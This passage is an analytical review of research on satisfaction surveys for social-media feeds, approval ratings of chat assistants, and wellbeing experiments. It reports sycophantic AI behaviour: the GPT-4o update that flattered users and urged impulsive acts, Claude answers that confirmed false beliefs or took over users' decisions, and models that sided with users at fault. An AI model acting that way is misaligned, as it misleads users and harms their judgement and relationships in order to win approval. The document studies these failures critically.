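Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, how well it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,872 and 76,263 answers. The answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those about worth and 0.58 with those about interests. (The 95% confidence intervals printed beside these figures, 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70, don't contain them, so there must be an error.) The intention to return was more closely correlated with worth for material such as learning and DIY, and with interests for celebrities, technology and fashion.

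Bakhshi and colleagues then tested which answers helped predict whether someone would return the next day. A model that used behaviour, demographics and facts about the video was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the answer about interests raised it only to 78.2% and the answer about worth left it at 78.0%. They regard this as a strength of their question, and it is one for a company that wants retention. But people's stated intention to return should predict their return better than their opinion of a video does. The result could also mean that whether a video was worth someone's time has little to do with whether they return the next day, as the examples of habit and lock-in suggest. A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict retention is still defining the user's interest by return visits.

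Answer options matter too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than four or five on five-point scales, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which makes it easier to distinguish between decent videos.

A company could also try different wordings until one gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask people whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but a question chosen for that purpose is weak evidence that users wanted the demotion.

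### Mood, self-presentation and the limits of prediction

Bakhshi and colleagues ask immediately after the video, while the viewer's emotional response is still fresh. This reduces memory errors, but it also means that a bad day at work can lower the rating. If moods vary at random, their effects largely average out over thousands of replies. Averaging doesn't help if mood is correlated with content. For example, if people watch cookery videos mostly late at night, when they are relaxed and easily pleased, the model may overestimate how satisfying cookery videos are because the ratings partly reflect the time of day.

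People may also give the answer they would like to be true of themselves, such as that the documentary was worth watching and the gossip wasn't. Survey designers sometimes try to avoid this by asking indirectly. Workshop participants had often seen significant differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and answers to a version about whether it would make people angry. The indirect question is easier to answer honestly, but the answer is partly a guess about other people. Surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons, because someone who wants to influence the feed can press "not interested" as often as she likes but can't choose when a randomly placed survey appears.

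The predictions are less accurate than the individual answers they replace. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers are both roughly bell-shaped, a video with an above-median prediction has about a 56% chance of getting an above-median answer, compared with 50% for a video picked at random. That difference may be useful over billions of rankings, but it is weak evidence that a particular person was satisfied.

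Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, got further with a different product, the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. They used a pop-up under the summary to ask people to rate it from one to five, and collected ratings for 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users. In ordinary search, engineers take more than thirty seconds on a clicked page as a good sign. Below an AI summary, it could mean that the summary had failed to answer the question, or that it had made the user curious to read more. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model first interpret each action in light of the search, the summary and the page, and then predict a rating. They trained the model by rewarding predictions close to the user's real rating and interpretations of the important actions that agreed with those of a more capable model.

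Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional method that used behaviour and 0.37 for the best that used only the search and the summary. So behaviour helps to predict how people will rate their satisfaction, provided that something interprets it. But even the best model was off by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale.

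The same experiment raises doubt about the ratings themselves. Four automatic checks of whether a summary was faithful to its sources all correlated below 0.1 with users' satisfaction, though a separate correctness score correlated at 0.29. The checks may be poor, or the summaries may not have varied much in faithfulness. It is also likely that people who have just read a summary often can't tell whether it is wrong. A viewer can judge whether a comedy clip was funny, but judging information depends partly on facts she doesn't have. This applies equally to thumbs ratings of chatbots.

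### What Twitter users wanted from their feed

Outsiders can also use surveys to judge a feed that a company has tuned for engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through a site for paid online tasks. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each post, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. Some took part several times, so the final data included 1,730 completed surveys.

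Participants wanted a slightly larger share of the posts in the engagement feed (64.8%) than in the chronological feed (62.6%), which showed the newest posts. Among political posts, they wanted a smaller share of those in the engagement feed (55.7%, compared with 59.8%) and said they did not want a larger share (22.0%, compared with 16.2%). They judged that 62% of the political posts in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards participants' political opponents, and its posts left participants feeling worse about those opponents.

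Across all posts, users in the audit mildly preferred the algorithm's choices, and they wanted more than half of the political posts it picked, so the evidence doesn't show that they disliked the algorithm. But the audit does undermine the idea that extra engagement measures extra benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running test in which users on Twitter's chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those on the ranked feed. Yet users in the audit wanted the ranked feed's posts barely more often than chronological ones.

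The comparison also depends on what the newest posts were. People choose whom to follow, so the chronological feed already reflects some of their preferences, and earlier recommendations had influenced those choices. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. February 2023 may also have been an unusual month. Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds, or about 8% of the total, and 151 times in the chronological ones. A news site alleged at the time that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts, and Musk denied this. Whatever the explanation, a feed in which one account is so prominent may not be typical of engagement ranking, or of X since then.

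Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty posts that each participant had rated and kept the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side.

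The simulation was a limited test of ranking by stated preference. Participants wanted nearly two thirds of the posts, so a typical person had about a dozen acceptable posts for ten places. The ranking could remove unwanted posts but had little basis for choosing among the rest. About half of the pool came from the engagement ranking, so polite posts from political opponents may have been rare in it. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by favouring posts without hostility towards opponents, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't increase. Whether a feed of agreeable views is a problem depends on whose interest is at stake. Someone who says she would rather not read her opponents may be reporting her preference accurately, and such a feed may harm public debate more than it harms her.

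Other audits are consistent with this result's findings on content. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared users' timelines with their subscriptions and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users and compared the basic human values expressed in the posts that X amplified with the values that users said they held. They trace the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself. Their test differs from asking users about individual posts, because a person can value kindness in general and still say yes to a particular cruel joke.

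### Whether survey-based ranking brings people back

A company would have a commercial reason to rank by survey answers if doing so improved retention. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models had correlated with long-term retention. Other models of theirs had not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that such surveys can increase retention, but in the body of the review they say they know of no "clear public evidence" on this. The claim therefore rested mostly on what companies had said about their private results.

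Companies have since published some experiments in which they added survey predictions to a live feed and compared it with the existing one. The table shows the results. Li and colleagues ran the test in two settings, and the table includes only the first.

| Test | Question the model learned from | What users said | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Does the video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Improved, no figure given |
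| Bakhshi and colleagues | Will you return for more like this? | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% | Like rate +0.169% | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Li and colleagues | Are you satisfied with this video? | Satisfied +0.929%, dissatisfied −0.652% | Watch time +0.563% | Seven-day measure +0.042% |

The retention gains are tiny. An increase of 0.030% is three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error from less than one to nearly six. That may be worth having on a platform with billions of sessions. But Bakhshi and colleagues ran their test for 14 days and Li and colleagues for seven, so neither test provides much evidence about long-term effects.

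Short tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality scores, including one for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. This experiment removed quality scores rather than survey predictions, but people may take months to notice that a feed has become better or worse, so a two-week test of a survey model could also mislead in either direction.

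In all three published tests, engagement rose along with the survey answers, which seems to contradict the idea that engagement and satisfaction diverge. One explanation is that videos nobody wants score badly on both measures, so removing them improves both. Another is that companies tend to launch, and write about, changes that do well on both. A model that raised satisfaction but cut watch time by 3% might never appear in a paper. Meta and Li and colleagues also judged their models partly by answers to the question they had trained on. This shows that the models can find videos that get better answers, but the result would be more convincing if users also gave better answers to a question not used in training, such as whether they had stayed longer than they meant to.

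Satisfaction with a whole product has proved much harder to raise. In 2018 Facebook tested the ranking changes behind its "meaningful social interactions" policy, and the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Even large platforms could not reliably detect any effect of most ranking changes on such answers. An internal Facebook document called these measures "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions. Changes that improve people's answers about individual videos may still improve the service as a whole, but by too little for these surveys to detect.

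Answers about individual clips may also fail to show how satisfied people are with a whole session. Someone who watches for ninety minutes might truthfully tap Satisfied after every clip and still be unhappy with the session. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a question about one recommendation doesn't capture the session around it. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day, and some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one. Waiting until the next session gives people time to reflect, but excludes those who don't come back.

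## User ratings of chat assistants

Developers use ratings of a chat assistant's answers to train the model, so ratings can change what the assistant writes, whereas a survey answer about a video can change the video's place in a feed but not its content. If raters reward a certain kind of answer, the assistant will give more answers of that kind to everyone, including people who have never rated anything.

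### How approval becomes an objective

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, as a company does with the weights in a feed.

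The signal for what people like commonly comes from a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. It learns from their choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores higher by 0.41, it is 60%.

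In an invented case, a man's girlfriend went to a concert instead of his office party. He has drafted a message telling her that she never supports him, and he asks an assistant whether he is wrong to be angry. In answer A, the assistant says he isn't wrong, he deserves someone who supports him, and he should send the message. In answer B, it says her absence must have hurt, asks whether she knew how much the party mattered to him, and warns that the word "never" will probably start a quarrel about whether she supported him on other occasions.

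Out of 100 raters, 60 prefer A. It is warmer, and it answers the question the man asked. The raters don't know his girlfriend and will never find out what happened next. The man sends his message, but she hadn't known that partners were invited, and they quarrel for a week. A month later he wishes he had asked her first. Suppose the developer had asked 100 people who got answers like A and 100 who got answers like B whether the advice had helped, and 45 of the first group and 70 of the second said yes. A preference model trained on the raters' choices scores A higher, but training it on those replies instead would make it score B higher.

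Training can also turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. In a standard version of the method, the result is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is larger the more tightly the developer holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the assistant started out giving A and B equally often. If β is 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time, in proportion to the raters' preferences. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, and the 40 raters who preferred B have almost no influence on the advice that anyone gets.

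Developers rarely train on approval alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often add synthetic examples based on written principles for how the model should behave, although human feedback still plays a central role. Whether an assistant drifts towards answers like A therefore depends on how much the other training signals counteract the effect of approval.

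### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

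OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the company's longer post of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

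An existing signal can lose influence in this way without anyone changing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs make up 30% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses above 40%, so a developer who tested only 20% and 30% would have missed it.

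Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The company's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These all measure stated satisfaction or engagement, so they were likely to favour a model that had just learned to earn more approval. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

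Some of the testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

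The rollback is good evidence that an assistant can pass tests of approval and still be worse for its users, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so an outside reader can't tell how much of the change came from it.

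User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend after the launch. People who had approved of individual answers may have got tired of a model that approved of everything, just as people can enjoy each clip they watch and still regret the session. The later feedback also came from far more people. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in future, but did not explain in either post how it would measure that satisfaction. Users also don't all want the same correction. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when a later version seemed cold.

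### Approval in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's account covers one faulty update. Sharma and colleagues looked for a more general link between approval and harm in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment instead. Three kinds of exchange count:

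- Claude confirms a doubtful belief, such as a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on him.
- A user hands over a moral judgement, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
- A user hands over a decision or action that involves her values, for instance by asking for the exact words of a message to her ex.

The researchers had language models screen the conversations and rate each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. That standard is loose on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every mild case moderate would also meet it.

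They used two sets of conversations, which gave different kinds of results:

| | General sample | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 million | More than 500,000 |
| Period | 12–19 December 2025 | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
| How a conversation got in | Random choice from consumer use | A user had pressed thumbs up or down |
| User adopted a false belief | 0.048% of conversations | Approval above the baseline |
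| User took an action at odds with her values | 0.018% of conversations | Approval well below the baseline |
| User adopted a value judgement that was not her own | None found | Approval well below the baseline |

Severe potential was rare in the general sample. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

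Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The same was true of those with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements or actions. The pattern was similar in every subject area the researchers examined, so subject matter alone doesn't explain it.

Where there were signs that the potential had become real, approval fell well below the baseline if users had taken actions or adopted value judgements that were not their own, but stayed above it if they had adopted false beliefs. Summaries from the general sample suggest why. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had written or helped to write. Many regretted it at once, and some felt that the words had not been theirs. In another group of about the same size,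 users had come to believe in conspiracies or surveillance, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs, and users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to press thumbs down.

The ratings partly reflect how the researchers sorted the conversations, so they don't establish that users rate bad advice lower once it has had its effect, except when the damage is to their beliefs. The researchers identified a regrettable action mainly by finding regret in the conversation, and someone who has just told Claude that she regrets taking its advice will tend to rate it badly. They identified a false belief by signs that the user had accepted it, such as thanking Claude for opening her eyes, and such a user will tend to rate it well. The count also leaves out people who regretted a message but never came back to say so. The true drop in approval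 after bad advice could therefore be much smaller than the reported drop.

The two sets also differ on value judgements. Sharma and colleagues found no user in the general sample who had clearly adopted a judgement that wasn't her own, yet they report a low approval rate for such cases. Those cases must come from the rated conversations, which cover a year instead of a week and, the researchers say, may contain a disproportionate number of problems. The low approval rate therefore applies to cases whose frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

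The main result has other limitations. As with surveys in feeds, the people who respond may not be typical. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a high rating may reflect the recipe a user got at the start and not what the assistant said about her marriage at the end. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, which they might have liked even better.

High potential for disempowerment isn't always bad for the user, either. A tired parent who asks how to handle a tantrum and gets sensible instructions has handed over a decision, and may be glad of it a month later. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The ratings do show that users don't mind these exchanges at the time, so a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shouldn't expect those ratings to discourage the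 harmful ones.

### Whether a preference model passes the tendency on

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude would reward such answers. They generated 3,600 conversations in which an answer might support a false belief or take over a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best from samples of increasing size, from a single answer, which involves no selection, to all 32, where its preferences have the most effect.

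The share of disempowering answers changed little as the sample grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model strongly favored them. A selector that always avoided such answers would have lowered the share, so better alternatives were often available and the preference model did not always select them. Still, the thumbs data would have suggested a clear rise, so a developer's preference model can evidently be less biased than users' raw approval, at least on artificial conversations designed to be difficult. The grader that sorted the answers also sometimes classified near-identical ones differently.

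The published examples make it harder to say which answers were better for users. In one, a tired user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to decide for her. In the first answer, the assistant tells her to stop and eat, take ten minutes away from the computer, then work for 45 minutes. In the second, it gives similar advice but adds that she knows her situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, but the grader counted the first as disempowering. I suspect many people in her position would prefer the first answer even on reflection, because she had asked for relief from deciding and the decision was small.

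The same style of answer is riskier when the decision is major or the assistant has heard only one side. In another example, a user has drafted a message to a roommate who keeps paying the bills late, but wonders whether to let it go for another month. The preferred answer urges the user to send the message and promises relief. Sending it might bring relief, but the assistant cannot know how the roommate will react.

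### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Randomised experiments can show how people would have reacted to a different answer, which the Claude study did not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

They began by measuring how often assistants side with their users. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a dispute, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had found against the writer. (The corresponding figure for humans is 0% by construction, because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had reached that verdict.)

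In the first two experiments, about 800 people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, wrote a message to the other person, and answered questions on seven-point scales. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to either a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, or a non-sycophantic one.

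The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were with the sycophantic version:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions, and they trusted it more. So a company that compared the two versions on ratings and intended return visits would have picked the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

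The difference in quality ratings was modest, at 0.46 points on the seven-point scale in the live chat. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the published margin of error implies that a person who talked to the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a person who talked to the other version about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% of raters who preferred answer A in the invented case, which was enough for strong training to make such answers almost universal, so a company can end up with a flattering assistant even if its users prefer flattery only slightly.

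Cheng and colleagues also found that neither giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that it came from an AI noticeably reduced its effect on their judgement. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much. Some participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. If people can't recognise flattery when a reply agrees with them, asking them to rate an assistant's honesty won't do much to reveal it.

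The effect may have occurred because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. These messages are closer to real behaviour than a rating of willingness to apologise, though the analysis was exploratory.

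The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. They compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, so part of the difference could be due to people backing down when criticised. Cheng and colleagues say neutral replies were difficult to construct because participants often read them as approval. The experiments also measured intentions stated within one session, not whether participants later made up with the other person or went back to the assistant.

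Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad for the user. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged that the person was in the wrong. In the live chat, participants brought their own conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, say they deliberately sought ambiguous, relatively low-stakes ones. Some participants may have been right all along, and a few may have been apologising too much for years. The experiment shows that sycophantic advice changed people's judgement regardless of who was right, and that people liked it, but not how many of them were worse off a month later. To find that out, researchers would have to ask them, and probably also the people they had quarrelled with.

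### Answers that users can check

Approval can still be a useful guide. Anderson and colleagues, who argue for an opt-in mode trained for users' longer-term wellbeing, accept that preference training works well where people can judge success immediately. Their examples are answers that follow instructions, explain something clearly or provide working code. A programmer who asks for a script to rename 500 files can run it on copies and check the result. If the names are wrong, she won't give the answer a thumbs-up, even if the assistant praised her question.

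Anderson and colleagues state this without testing it, but it fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the potential for disempowerment was lowest in software and other technical subjects and highest in relationships. In relationships, the result of an answer may take weeks to appear, and nobody finds out what a different answer would have led to. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure whether the code worked, so their finding isn't direct evidence that ratings of code are accurate.

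Even with code, a user can check only part of the result. She can see that a script renamed her files, but may not see that it will overwrite two of them next month when their dates match. A payment page may pass every test and still leak card numbers. Her thumbs-up is therefore better evidence that the code ran than that it was safe, and a developer who trains a model on such ratings alone may get code that is better at passing a quick look. Ratings of explanations that seem clear have the same problem, as with the AI search summaries that people rated highly with little regard to how faithful they were.

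A thumbs-down may be more informative than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less reliable because, for example, a user who would notice code crashing might miss a hidden flaw and rate the code highly. Ratings may therefore be more useful for finding failures than as a score to maximise. But this depends on users noticing the failure, and a user whose assistant tells her that her ex was entirely to blame for their divorce may not notice anything wrong.

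## Measuring reflective wellbeing

A user may not recognise bad advice until a month later, after she has acted on it. Finding this out requires asking her again later or checking how she is doing. Methods range from a one-line question the next morning to experiments in which users give up the product for weeks. Each depends on a different assumption about which of a user's judgements, or which part of her life, represents her interest.

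### Asking about regret

Asking people a day or a month later whether the time was worth it assumes that they judge better then because they know more. How long to wait depends on how long the consequences take to appear. The woman with the video app knew by breakfast how she had slept, while the man who sent his girlfriend an angry message needed a month to see its effects. But few people can remember after a month whether a particular clip was worth watching, so next-month questions suit decisions and subscriptions better than videos.

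The wording determines what the person compares her choice with. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, separate two standards for apps that suggest places to go. By one, a suggestion is good if the outing is likely to be worth more than the trip costs. By the other, it is good if the expected regret is small, where

regret = net value of the best available alternative − net value of what the person did

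Suppose a restaurant across town gives a diner enjoyment worth 8, minus 4 for petrol and traffic, while a café round the corner gives 6, minus 1 for getting there. The restaurant has a net value of 4, so it was worth the trip, but the café's net value is 5, so the regret is 1. The diner could truthfully say both that the restaurant was worth it and that she would rather have gone to the café. The second answer is closer to what Parfit wanted to know about *King Lear* and the party.

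Uğurel and Yabe tested their standards on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone if she had chosen differently. A user who answers a regret question has to imagine it. Uğurel and Yabe's formula is also demanding, since it compares the user's choice with the best option available, which people choosing for themselves often miss. It would be fairer to compare her choice with what she would have done instead, which for the woman in the example might have been sleeping or using another video app.

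In a five-day trial, researchers at Google DeepMind measured whether people regretted sharing personal information with a chat assistant (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The 992 participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the model had no information about the user, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. On the last day, participants rated how far they agreed that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Compared with the version that had no information, average regret on the seven-point scale was 0.14 points higher with the questionnaire profile and 0.08 points higher with the summaries. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

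That is weak evidence that personalisation causes no regret. The margin of error for the questionnaire group runs from slightly less regret to about 0.3 points more. Participants also answered straight after their fifth conversation, before their disclosures could have had any consequences. Some may not have realised how much they had disclosed, and they couldn't regret disclosures they hadn't noticed. In the group whose model remembered earlier conversations, the number of personal details people mentioned seemed to grow faster from day to day, yet they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.

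### Goals and limits set in advance

A company can also ask users what they want before they start, and check later whether they got it. Anderson and colleagues propose training assistants for outcomes that include sustained progress towards goals. Someone who wants to learn Spanish could record a short conversation in January and another in April, and a teacher could compare the two. Unlike a rating, this evidence doesn't depend on how the learner feels about the app.

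A goal measure uses a person's earlier plan as the standard, although the woman with the video app was glad of twenty minutes she hadn't planned. People also abandon goals for good reasons. A man who asks an assistant to help him get into law school may decide, after a month of talking it over, that he would hate being a lawyer. The assistant may have served him very well, though he has made no progress on his goal. A company could also improve its figures by steering people towards goals that are easy to reach. Asking people at the end whether the goal still seems worth having would catch some of these cases.

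The limits people set for themselves are a related measure, with the advantage of being observable in behaviour. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some were given a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with no payment for using it. Over twelve weeks, this group's use of the apps under study fell by about 16%. Other participants were paid to cut down for a few weeks, and they continued to use their phones less after the payments stopped. This suggests that their earlier use was partly habit, which supports the earlier doubt about inferring satisfaction from return visits.

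Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use an economic model to attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The figure depends on the assumption that what people want for themselves in advance is what they really want, much as Kleinberg and colleagues give priority to people's far-sighted preferences. The fall in phone use is firmer evidence because people chose the limits freely, but it doesn't show that every minute above a limit was wasted.

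### Questionnaires about life as a whole

Wellbeing scales don't mention the product. A short depression questionnaire asks how often the person has felt down or lost interest in things, and a loneliness scale asks how often she lacks company or feels left out. The scales can therefore pick up effects that users don't notice or don't connect with the product, such as the gradual replacement of time with friends by time on an app. Using them to measure a person's interest assumes that it lies in how her life seems to her, or in being free of particular troubles, and that the product affects this enough to be detected.

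Comparing heavy users with light users won't show how a product affects wellbeing, because a lonely person may turn to an app for company, and someone whose life is going well may have no time for it. Studies of loneliness among users of companion AI have the same problem. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared experimental results with ordinary survey data for the same people. Judged against the experiment, the usual non-experimental methods gave wrong results, and the errors weren't consistently in one direction. So a company can't assume that the correlation exaggerates the harm, or the benefit, and correct for it.

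### Taking the product away

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to stop using a product for a while and compare them with users who continue. The method assumes that a product is good for people if they do better with it than without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who deactivated their accounts reported higher wellbeing and spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. A hedonist would count these results as a gain, but they are mixed under an objective-list theory that includes knowledge as part of wellbeing.

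The 2025 paper reports two much larger experiments, which a team of academics and Meta employees ran before the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A random 27% stayed off for six weeks and the rest for only the first week, so the experiments measured the effect of five extra weeks off. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups knew the study was about giving up social media, so one group was less likely to answer differently just to please the researchers.

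At the end, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result would have been statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but it was not significant (p = 0.14) after the researchers applied their preplanned adjustment for testing dozens of other outcomes, most of them political.

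Both effects are small. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a person who left Facebook for six weeks would have a better score than one who left for a week about 51.7% of the time. Allcott and colleagues note that the average psychological intervention in a published review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. A small average can hide large effects on a few people, since the average would also be 0.06 if six people in every hundred improved by a full standard deviation and the other 94 didn't change. The results suggest larger effects of Facebook on people over 35 and of Instagram on women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not specified these comparisons in advance.

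The survey may also have missed some of the effect. Participants could use their accounts again from 4 November, but the survey ran until 18 November, so for those who answered last, the "past four weeks" included two weeks with access. The sample leaves out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stay off the platforms, and those people may get the most from them.

How people spent the freed time matters even more for interpreting the result. Data from participants' phones showed that most of the time saved on Facebook, and all of the time saved on Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with other phone use, and provides little evidence about how phone use compares with walks or dinner with friends. If Instagram and the apps that replaced it were equally bad for people, the experiment would find no effect from giving up Instagram, even if spending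 that time offline would have helped.

### How many people a trial needs

Effects of this size explain why companies rarely choose between versions of a product by their users' wellbeing. If life satisfaction on a scale from zero to ten has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. That is what one would see if one user in ten moved up by a single point. To detect it among the ordinary differences between people, a trial needs many participants. With two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

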